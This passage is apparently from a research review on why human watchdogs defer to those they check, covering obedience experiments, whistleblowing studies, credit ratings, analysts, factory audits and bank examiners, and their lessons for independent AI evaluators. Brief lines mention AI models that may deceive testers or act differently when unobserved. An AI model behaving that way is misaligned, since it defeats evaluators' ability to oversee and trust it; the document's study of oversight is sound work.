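The best-known experiment on authority gave participants no financial reason to obey. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he told them was a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man received $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever he did next.

The man played the teacher. A learner, who was secretly working for Milgram, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, moving up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he made no further sound. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four scripted prompts, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

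Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Milgram had described the set-up in advance to 14 psychology students, who guessed on average that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they obeyed an experimenter who had no power to punish them. Most later rated the last shocks as extremely painful.

Ethical rules have since made it very difficult to repeat the full procedure in the United States, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated only part of it. He ran 70 adults through a later version of the experiment, in which the learner protests aloud, and stopped each session at 150 volts, when participants first heard the protest. In Milgram's data, 79% of those who went past that point continued to the end, which let Burger estimate how many of his own participants would have done so. They were only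 slightly less obedient than Milgram's.

The estimate assumes that people today would behave like Milgram's participants after 150 volts, which nobody can check without letting participants continue past that point. Elms (2009), who had worked as Milgram's research assistant, questioned how closely Burger had replicated the original. A Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński found even higher obedience in 2015, but Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* points out that the team used weaker shocks.

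Burger also ran a version in which participants saw another person, who was working with the experimenter, refuse to go on. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience. If the same holds among AI evaluators, one organisation's public refusal to accept a developer's terms may do little to embolden the others. That is far from certain, because an evaluator has weeks to think about another's example, while Burger's participants had minutes.

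Some experiments find less obedience. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told people to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant who kept failing a task, and only 30% obeyed throughout. How often people obey depends on the situation, so the 65% rate in Milgram's first experiment can't be assumed to apply to evaluators.

Very little from Milgram's obedience experiments transfers directly to AI evaluation. They tested direct orders from someone in the room, while self-censorship needs no order. Evaluators also work with colleagues, often know as much as the people they deal with, and can usually consult a lawyer before answering. The experiments are more relevant when a developer explicitly demands a redaction, or when an embedded evaluator gets an instruction in the developer's office. Even then, staying silent probably feels less wrong than pressing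 a shock switch, because the harm is uncertain and far away, so the experiments may understate how readily people go along with it.

### Saying one would report, and reporting

Milgram's participants could obey or refuse, but a watchdog can also report wrongdoing. Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo gave 149 participants this third option in *To defy or not to defy* (2012). An experimenter told them about a planned study of sensory deprivation, which had badly frightened earlier volunteers, and asked them to write an enthusiastic message persuading other students to take part. They could write it, decline, or report the experimenter to a research committee.

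Of the participants, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other people and asked what they would do, only 4% thought they would comply.

The researchers found no significant differences in personality or background between those who obeyed, refused and reported. This fits the idea that the situation matters more than character, but the evidence is weak. Only about 14 of the 149 participants (nine per cent) reported, and only very large differences would be detectable in a group that small.

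Of the experiments on authority, this one is the most relevant to AI watchdogs, because participants did not face a screaming victim and reporting carried no obvious penalty. Most people still did what the person in charge asked. Sincere predictions of how people would behave were almost the reverse of what happened, which is a reason to discount what evaluators say they would do, even if many of them sincerely promise in a survey to go public if a developer tries to suppress a serious finding.

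However, the participants had no professional duty to speak up, and the request surprised them. An evaluator can decide months ahead what it will publish, put that in a contract and announce it publicly, which makes it harder to back down. Professional auditors also routinely report unwelcome findings. The 9% figure is weak evidence of how often they do so, and stronger evidence that unrehearsed intentions are unreliable.

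### How others treat people who report

None of these participants had to keep dealing with the people they reported. In *Nobody Likes a Rat*, Ernesto Reuben and Matthew Stephenson (2013) studied what happens when they do. Group members could lie to earn more money, and others in the group could report the lie and have the liar punished. When membership was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable.

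The results changed when groups could choose their members. Groups generally shunned people who had reported lies, even when nobody in the group was lying. Dishonest people could then form groups in which lying was common and nobody reported it.

People in AI evaluation choose whom to hire and work with, and developers choose their evaluators, so those with a record of exposing problems could gradually be excluded from the field. The shunning by honest groups is the more troubling part of the result because it suggests that a developer with nothing to hide might still prefer an evaluator that has never embarrassed anyone. The signalling argument in the previous section predicts that such a developer would seek out a strict evaluator.

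The comparison is closest for employees and for evaluators who share offices and friends with developers' staff. People may resent an outside evaluator less than a group member who tells on another, because everyone knows from the start that finding fault is the evaluator's job. The experiment also had no audience, whereas an evaluator that loses one developer's goodwill may gain standing with journalists, funders and governments.

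In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo created a laboratory version of a firm that broke the law for its own gain at the public's expense, and let employees report it. They varied whether reporting earned a financial reward and whether other people could express approval or disapproval of the employee's decision. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken people's other reasons for reporting.

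The prospect of public judgement encouraged employees to report fraud when the public understood the harm it did to them, but discouraged reporting when the public was less aware of that harm. This is bad news for AI watchdogs, whose warnings often concern technical evidence of harm that hasn't happened yet. A whistleblower who expects the public to see a disloyal employee making a fuss about an obscure test result has another reason to keep quiet. Explaining the risks to the public might therefore encourage more warnings, although a fraud with a known cost in a laboratory experiment is much easier to explain than a model that might be deceiving its testers.

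The finding on rewards applies better to employees than to outside evaluators. An evaluator paid for each danger it found would have a reason to exaggerate, and its warnings would be easy to dismiss. The bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem by rewarding accuracy instead of violations, but that works only where someone can check the findings.

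## What field data from finance and inspection show

Apart from the pollution audits in Gujarat, the experiments put little at stake for their participants. Credit raters, stock analysts, factory inspectors and bank examiners have careers to protect, and researchers have studied how their behavior varies with who pays them or gives them access. But nobody assigned those arrangements at random, so each comparison has at least one rival explanation.

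### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but now borrowers pay for most of them and investors read them for free. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the change came in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying made it easier for customers to share the ratings they had bought.

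Moody's began charging borrowers for bond ratings four years before its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P), which switched from charging investors in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, it rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap closed. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the borrower about $51,000 a year.

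Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out anything that affected all ratings, such as the state of the economy. It doesn't rule out other changes at S&P, which chose when to switch and may also have revised its methods. However, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change of method would probably have raised other ratings as well. If AI evaluators behave similarly, their reports might be only slightly too favorable on average, but most of the leniency would be in the reports that matter most to developers.

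Higher ratings may still be accurate, because S&P could have been too strict before. Better evidence on accuracy comes from *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011), which found that firms with a longer relationship with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. The ratings advantage was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these firms' bonds. Investors could check ratings against years of defaults, but readers of AI evaluations have almost nothing to check those evaluations against.

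### Competition between rating agencies

Competition between rating agencies can help borrowers shop for a favourable rating. Shopping is difficult in the US corporate bond market because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued bonds, even when the issuer refuses to pay for the rating, so this market shows what other effects competition might have.

A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where its market share rose more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, tracked bond prices less closely, and predicted defaults less well. In one calculation, firms with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating when Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely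 when it had a large one.

Fitch might have grown fastest where defaults were hardest to predict, which could also explain the weaker predictions. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from company accounts, which were no less useful in industries where Fitch was strong. They think competition made a good reputation less valuable, because an agency that shares the market expects less future business. In the access model, that is a smaller *R*. The effect is still debated, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* against the rival view that agencies don't sacrifice their reputation by inflating ratings.

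Who the competitor is also seems to matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research finding that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when a second agency entered a market that had only one. AI evaluation, with its few specialist organisations, may be closer to that market than to the corporate bond market, so a second evaluator could still be useful even if a tenth would not.

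### Stock analysts who criticise a company

Stock analysts advise investors on whether to buy a company's shares. The company doesn't pay them for this advice, though it may do other business with their employers. Its managers can make the analysts' work much easier by talking to them. Analysts therefore resemble a nonprofit like METR more closely than rating agencies do.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, asked whether managers tell critical analysts less. They couldn't observe private conversations, so they inferred access from how accurately an analyst forecast the company's earnings compared with other analysts. They examined roughly 20,000 recommendations made between September 1993 and June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts who upgraded a company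 improved their relative accuracy significantly more than analysts who downgraded one. Matsumoto said managers could shut out a critic by, for instance, cancelling meetings or not returning phone calls.

The accuracy gap might also arise because analysts pay less attention to a company after advising clients to sell it. A change in US law makes this explanation less likely. In October 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) stopped companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. The gap existed before the rule but did not show up after it, whereas a gap caused by inattention should have continued. The data after the rule cover less than two years, though, so a smaller gap could have gone unnoticed.

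These results are evidence that critics lost access, and so that *p*, the added chance of losing access in the access model, was above zero. Matsumoto suggested that analysts who expect to lose information might be less inclined to publish a negative report in the first place. The access model works the same way, but the study didn't measure this effect, so it doesn't show how many analysts kept quiet to protect their access.

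Regulation FD did not end favouritism. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew 2008) examined transcripts of calls held after the rule, in which companies discussed their earnings and took questions from analysts. It found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Among analysts who downgraded a company, only the less prestigious took less part in its calls afterwards. AI developers might similarly be more willing to shut out a little-known evaluator than METR, in which case new evaluators would risk the most by publishing criticism.

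Executives can control quite precisely who asks questions on earnings calls. *Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2013) explains that many companies use a system that shows them who has joined and who wants to ask a question, and that they tell the operator over a private line whom to call on next. In 2013, an analyst with a negative view of Amazon told *The Seattle Times* that he had been unable to ask questions on its calls.

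Cohen and colleagues studied 91,878 earnings calls in five countries and found that companies that mainly called on favourable analysts later had more bad earnings surprises and corrected their accounts more often. Critics may have chosen not to speak, so the researchers looked separately at calls that ended because nobody had more questions. On those calls, a lack of critical voices did not significantly predict poor shareholder returns. This suggests that managers were keeping critics out, but the researchers could not get lists of the analysts who asked to speak and were passed over.

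The finding suggests that outsiders would have reason to worry if they learned that a developer had quietly dropped its toughest evaluator before releasing a model, even if they saw no test results. They could learn this only if evaluators were free to say when a developer had refused or reduced their access.

Access to management also helps an analyst's career. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) compares colleagues who lost their jobs when their brokerages closed. Analysts whom companies had often invited to ask early questions did better in the job market, partly because they were more skilled. In *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) found that brokers who hosted investor conferences for a company issued more accurate forecasts about it than other brokers, even after Regulation FD required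 equal access to important facts. Valuable conversations evidently continued under that rule, and they probably would under a rule giving all qualified AI evaluators the same access to a model.

### Factory inspectors

Many large brands hire auditing companies to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, but these checks can fail badly. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors had certified the factory's working conditions.

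*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories, such as industry, could not explain the results.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or a middleman paid than when the brand paid (5.9 instead of 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. Each extra course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so about four extra courses matched the gap between payers. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams.

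The true number of violations is unknown, and a factory might have been in better shape when it paid for the audit. But interviews indicated that brands nearly always decided who paid, and that a factory's record did not affect their decision. The researchers also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, since factories tend to fix problems over time. These are good reasons to take the results seriously, though interviews are much weaker evidence than random assignment would be.

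The payment effect looks small compared with the results from Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things, and the Gujarat reforms changed much more than who paid the auditors. The factories in this study also had less chance to shop for a lenient auditor, because the brands usually arranged the audits. Its result may be the better guide to what would happen if AI evaluators kept their present methods and only their source of funding changed.

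The effect of returning auditors is relevant to METR, which has assessed the same few companies repeatedly. Short and colleagues suggest that the effect may arise because auditors grow friendly with managers or because they keep looking where they found problems last time. Sending different people would help with both problems, and an evaluator could do that without giving up its relationship with the developer.

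More independence did not always produce better audits. In *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand was auditing its suppliers, so this finding does not support letting AI developers audit themselves. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a large customer or government department testing a model before buying it.

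### Bank examiners who work inside banks

Some bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, so they are an obvious comparison for embedded AI evaluators, and Anthropic has made that comparison. The best-known account of how this arrangement can go wrong comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed), which supervises some of America's largest banks.

In 2009, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to work out what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight of its senior vice presidents. *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to the Senate, summarises their findings that staff were too deferential to their superiors and that the whole organisation was too deferential to the banks. A fear of speaking up was a "very frequent theme" of their interviews.

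CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes a report in which one supervisor said, in a footnote, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." Some interviewees blamed the examiners' lack of seniority, training and confidence. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, adds that managers used consensus and layers of vetting to weaken findings. If so, the final conclusion would have been mild even if the examiner had been candid.

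The deference is more surprising because the banks could not refuse to hand over information. Beim's explanation is that examiners had a right to data but needed bankers to tell them what the data meant. Around 1980, when he worked at a bank, he spent several hours explaining swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, to a team from the New York Fed, but the officials left with only an elementary understanding. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report as saying that many examiners believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process".

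A law that guaranteed access to AI developers would therefore remove only part of an evaluator's dependence. It could make a company hand over training records, but it could not make the company's engineers helpful in explaining them. Evaluators with enough expertise would need less of that help.

Beim also blamed regulators' hope of a better-paid job in banking, and wanted Congress to make them wait three years after leaving government before working in the industry they had regulated. He called what he had seen at the New York Fed a "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator is too timid to enforce its rules. His report found no evidence that the New York Fed had put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

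The report was confidential and became public only because a commission investigating the crisis subpoenaed it. It attracted much more attention in September 2014, when ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made of her colleagues. Beim described her as outspoken and noted that the New York Fed had soon dismissed her. He wrote that in the recordings, the lead examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs tells colleagues he will press Goldman hard but is then timid.

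The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance, not for raising concerns. A Fed official had also told a Senate subcommittee in 2011 that when the Fed had significant concerns about a complex firm, it raised them "forcefully with senior management" (quoted in *Senate Hearing 113-570*). The recordings cover only one examiner's time at the Fed, so they can't establish how the Fed usually behaved. But Beim had described much the same timidity five years earlier, before he knew anything about Segarra.

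None of this proves that working inside banks caused the deference. Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere, and he was asking people to explain a disaster after it happened. The Fed's hierarchy, which he compared to an army, could explain much of the silence. An organisation as small as METR has fewer layers in which a finding could get lost.

An AI developer can withdraw its invitation to embedded evaluators, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home. But bank examiners mostly report in confidence to their own agency. An evaluator that is free to publish, and willing to, can put pressure on a company in a way that the New York Fed's examiners couldn't.

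### Enron and the people who expose fraud

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while also selling it consulting services. After Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

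Enron is weaker evidence about independence than its fame suggests, because many auditors sold consulting to clients that never had a scandal. Broader research conflicts. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review studies of several industries and conclude that monitors tend to be more lenient when they can sell other services to the firm. But Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando argue in *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* that research does not support the popular belief that independence improves the quality of reported earnings. Differences in other oversight may explain part of this conflict. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* describes research in which the link between auditor independence and earnings quality depended heavily on whether the company was also badly governed.

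Auditors are often not the people who expose fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of them. Employees exposed about a sixth, and journalists and industry regulators also exposed many. Auditors, investors and the financial regulator exposed fewer than their official roles would suggest.

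In about four-fifths of the cases in which the employee who exposed the fraud was named, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Employees came forward more often in health care, where the law can give whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers. The study could include only frauds that somebody exposed, so it provides little evidence of how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

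Like employees who report fraud, AI employees see things that outsiders don't. But fraud is illegal and has victims who lost money, while an AI developer can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law. An AI whistleblower may therefore have no crime to report and no recovered money to share in.

### How far the findings apply to AI

In both credit ratings and factory audits, watchdogs were somewhat more lenient when they were paid by the party they were judging. But a watchdog paid by someone else isn't necessarily neutral. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a draft paper by Fazeli (2020), found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. His explanation is that regulations make highly rated bonds cheaper or easier for some investors to hold, so those investors benefit when risky bonds get generous ratings.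 The philanthropists who fund AI evaluators also have views. A donor who worries about AI might prefer alarming results, which would push an evaluator in the opposite direction from its need for access.

AI evaluation will be much harder to study than any of these industries. Bonds default and companies report their earnings every quarter, so researchers can eventually tell whose judgement was wrong. The worst AI dangers may never happen, even if the warnings about them were sound. There are also very few AI evaluations to study. Researchers found an 8% difference across almost 17,000 factory audits, but nobody could detect a difference of that size in the 22 assessments that METR lists.

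Losing access probably hurts an AI evaluator more than a stock analyst. A company that stops talking to an analyst must still publish its accounts, and most analysts can turn to other companies in the same industry. An evaluator that a developer shuts out may have to wait for the model's release, and only a handful of other companies build anything comparable. The main consideration on the other side is that shutting out an evaluator would attract more publicity. Few people notice when a company stops taking an analyst's questions, but if Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, it would be in the news the same day.

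## What surveys and interviews say about staying silent

Field data can show that auditors report fewer violations when a factory pays them, but not what the auditors were thinking. The simplest way to learn why people hold back criticism is to ask them, though people who kept quiet before may do so again in an interview, or may never have noticed that they were holding anything back.

### Why employees say nothing to their bosses

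Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about a problem they thought was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable raising concerns.

Twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, 10 thought that speaking up would change nothing, and nine feared punishment, such as losing a promotion. With numbers this close, another 40 people might well have produced a different order, but fear of punishment was clearly only one reason among several. In the access model, people who expect to change nothing have a low *B*, so guaranteeing their access would not make them speak. One research engineer described access dependence almost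 exactly when he said he did not want to risk offending a partner who gave him "access to a lot of information".

Whether people spoke up also depended on the topic. Fifteen of the 40 had kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or boss, and some could speak freely about a particular project but not about how the organisation was run. If evaluators behave similarly, they will report more frankly on a model's test scores than on the judgement of the executives who decided to release it.

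Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. This doesn't fit the spiral of silence very well, because these employees kept quiet even though they thought others shared their view. An evaluator who learns that others share its doubts might likewise wait for someone else to publish them.

Milliken and colleagues recruited their interviewees from part-time MBA classes, which probably attract ambitious people with careers to protect. The 85% figure also counts anyone who had kept quiet even once, so it doesn't measure how often people stay silent.

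Some employees may also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation (190 interviews, according to Business Psychology) and found them reluctant to make even suggestions meant to help the company. They then wrote survey questions to measure five of these beliefs, and the answers improved predictions of who stayed silent at work. One belief is that speaking up harms a career, and another is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that people sometimes feel this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

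A survey that asked evaluators only whether they feared a developer would miss this kind of silence. The belief about solid data is especially hard to assess, because waiting for solid data is also good science. An evaluator could sincerely say that every finding it dropped was too uncertain to publish. It would be better to ask whether the evaluator demands more evidence for bad news about a developer than for good news.

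Feeling powerless also keeps people quiet. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan that support this: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries.

### Intending to report and actually reporting

Much of the research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do, because people who have reported wrongdoing are hard to find. Oelrich (2021) notes in *Intention without action?* that one research team needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

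Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to compare intentions to report wrongdoing with actual reporting. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intentions than to actual reporting. Factors that predict intentions in a survey can therefore be much weaker predictors of what people do. This agrees with the gap Bocchiaro and colleagues found between predicted and actual defiance.

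Oelrich points out that the 26 samples came from studies with different designs, and that some factors had been measured only for intentions or only for actions. He compared intentions and actions within a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors mattered for imagined and real decisions about corruption and fraud, but when employees were only imagining the decision, they underestimated retaliation and the employer's compliance measures, such as training or a code of conduct.

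The two studies partly disagree, since workplace conditions mattered less for real decisions in the first and more in the second. Oelrich's comparison is fairer because he asked everyone the same kinds of questions, though he still relied on employees' own accounts of what they had done. If he is right, an evaluator who says the risk of losing access would not affect its reports is probably underestimating the risk's effect. Formal procedures, such as publication terms agreed in advance, may also help more than evaluators expect.

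Oelrich found no sign that status or power within a company made people more likely to report. This is consistent with the finding about powerlessness, because senior people can feel powerless too. Oelrich's result suggests that a well-known evaluator would not necessarily be more candid than an obscure one.

### What AI auditors say about access and the law

In 2022, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a survey of 152 people who audited AI systems. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 7% used a standard framework for a whole audit. More than 65% said their work lacked accountability, which the survey defined as a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. Auditors who expect no response to their findings have the same reason to stay silent as the employees who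 thought speaking up was pointless.

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, charities, newsrooms and government agencies. They asked which tools people used and what obstacles they met. The remarks about independence are more persuasive because the interviewees had not been invited to accuse companies of anything. But the researchers did not count how many people held each view, so the quotations show only that some auditors think this way.

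One auditor from a civil society group said that companies usually let in only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology, which is the selection problem described in the theory section. Others said that companies often make auditors explain what they intend to study before granting access to data. A company can then refuse an unwelcome study or prepare for it.

A journalist called inside access "a trap", because someone inside sees only a small part of what is happening. The journalist preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside, since the outputs are what affect people. That works for a social media feed, which anyone can observe, but not for a model that the developer hasn't released.

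Auditors who work without company access also face risks. In the United States, they worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that might make it a crime to collect data in breach of a website's terms. The journalist described an "insane" amount of legal work before a single data-collection tool could go ahead, and thought an exemption from this law would help more than a right of access run by the platforms. Another interviewee expected attacks on researchers to increase "as soon as our work becomes threatening enough". Auditors who do not need a company's permission can therefore still have a reason to choose a less threatening subject.

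### What evaluators of frontier models say

In autumn 2026, reporters began asking similar questions about the people who test the most capable models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about AI evaluators, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

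Bauer-Kahan's account matches the access model's prediction almost word for word, but it is second-hand. She did not say who had told her this, how many people had, or what they had left out. She also had a reason to repeat it, because it supports the case for regulation. Her account is good evidence that some evaluators feel the pressure, but it does little to show how often they give in.

Evaluators speaking under their own names complained mainly about working conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Conrad Stosz of Transluce described transparency about evaluations as "quite poor overall". Both criticised the industry as a whole, which is safer than criticising a company that might invite them back. SecureBio, by contrast, named OpenAI when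 it disclosed how little time it had been given.

Kokotajlo told NPR that the terms evaluators accept depend on "how much dignity they have". That is a harsh judgement, since evaluators have few alternatives and one who refuses bad terms may leave the work to someone less scrupulous.

First-hand accounts of social deference are harder to find. METR has disclosed its social ties to AI companies, but those ties show only that bias is possible. None of the evaluators quoted here said that a friendship, a grant or the hope of a job had kept them quiet. People find it easier to complain about a deadline than to admit going easy on a friend, and if Detert and Edmondson are right, many who go easy on a friend would not see it that way.

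Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, described in 2021 how researchers who rely on the industry's computing resources face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Adan and colleagues draw on her account, but they worked from documents and did not interview the evaluators they studied. Their findings therefore concern who controlled the resources, not how anyone responded.

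### What staff inside AI companies say

Staff see more than evaluators do, and some have described why they might not report what they see. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. Its *Call on AI Companies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

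AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed. Employees who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI was using the interviews to campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The second comment is still informative because it describes a penalty that would be very hard to prove, since an employee who stops getting interesting projects can't easily show why.

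Companies' own accounts are more reassuring. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), they listed channels such as managers, legal departments, independent third parties and regulators. In November 2025, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that OpenAI had made its policy public and that Anthropic planned to share more about its own. But these answers came from employers, and a list of channels does not show whether staff would use them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint.

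AIWI has documented six named cases of AI insiders raising concerns and 16 anonymous ones, and observed that anonymous reporting had far outpaced public disclosure within a year. This may be because insiders held critical views that they were afraid to express under their own names. It could also mean that more journalists were looking for anonymous sources.

AIWI has since invited staff at six companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) to take an anonymous survey, and plans to publish a report. If the answers are harsher than the companies' own accounts, that would suggest that staff are hiding their views, but only if the people who respond are similar to those who don't.

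### Deference or strategy

Many people who cooperate with AI companies would deny that they are being deferential. AIWI, which is not a timid organisation, argues that internal channels have to work because most concerns will come up inside companies first. It cites data from a US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally. But all of them later went to the regulator, so the figure leaves out everyone who tried internally and then gave up.

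Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for "deeper changes". On this view, a friendly evaluator may achieve more than one with a legal order. Bauer-Kahan replies, in effect, that without strong legal requirements a company may run tests just to reassure the public.

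AIWI's own conduct shows how hard it is to tell strategy from deference. It wrote in a post that it had good reason to believe several companies' whistleblowing policies broke EU law, but it did not name the companies there and offered details by private message. The Information reported that one company, which also remains unnamed, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during the campaign. AIWI may have had respectable reasons for withholding the names: it may have wanted to keep negotiating, feared a lawsuit, or thought its evidence too thin, since it was relying on the little information that companies had made public.

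Cooperation looks more like a strategy when a watchdog says beforehand what it will do if cooperation fails. AIWI partly did this by saying it would first show companies the business case for better policies, then encourage employees to demand them, and then turn to public pressure. An evaluator could commit to publishing any serious problem that a developer has not fixed by a certain date. Without such a commitment, the evaluator can keep waiting indefinitely and may not notice that it is staying silent about the problem.

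### Public dissent

People in the field sometimes express alarm publicly, as in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". But employers endorsed that letter, so signing it was much less risky than signing something an employer opposed. It is weak evidence that its signers would publicly accuse their own company of hiding a danger.

Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote openly that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching, NPR reported. The problem he described undermines a safeguard that his own employer relies on, but it is a scientific problem that affects every developer, and OpenAI itself acknowledges that evaluation is difficult.

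In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators also signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and get the same access as a company's own safety staff. So evaluators are willing to say publicly that their position is compromised, at least in a large group and without naming a company. Signing together also helps those who are afraid to speak out first.

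### Who is missing, and why silence is hard to survey

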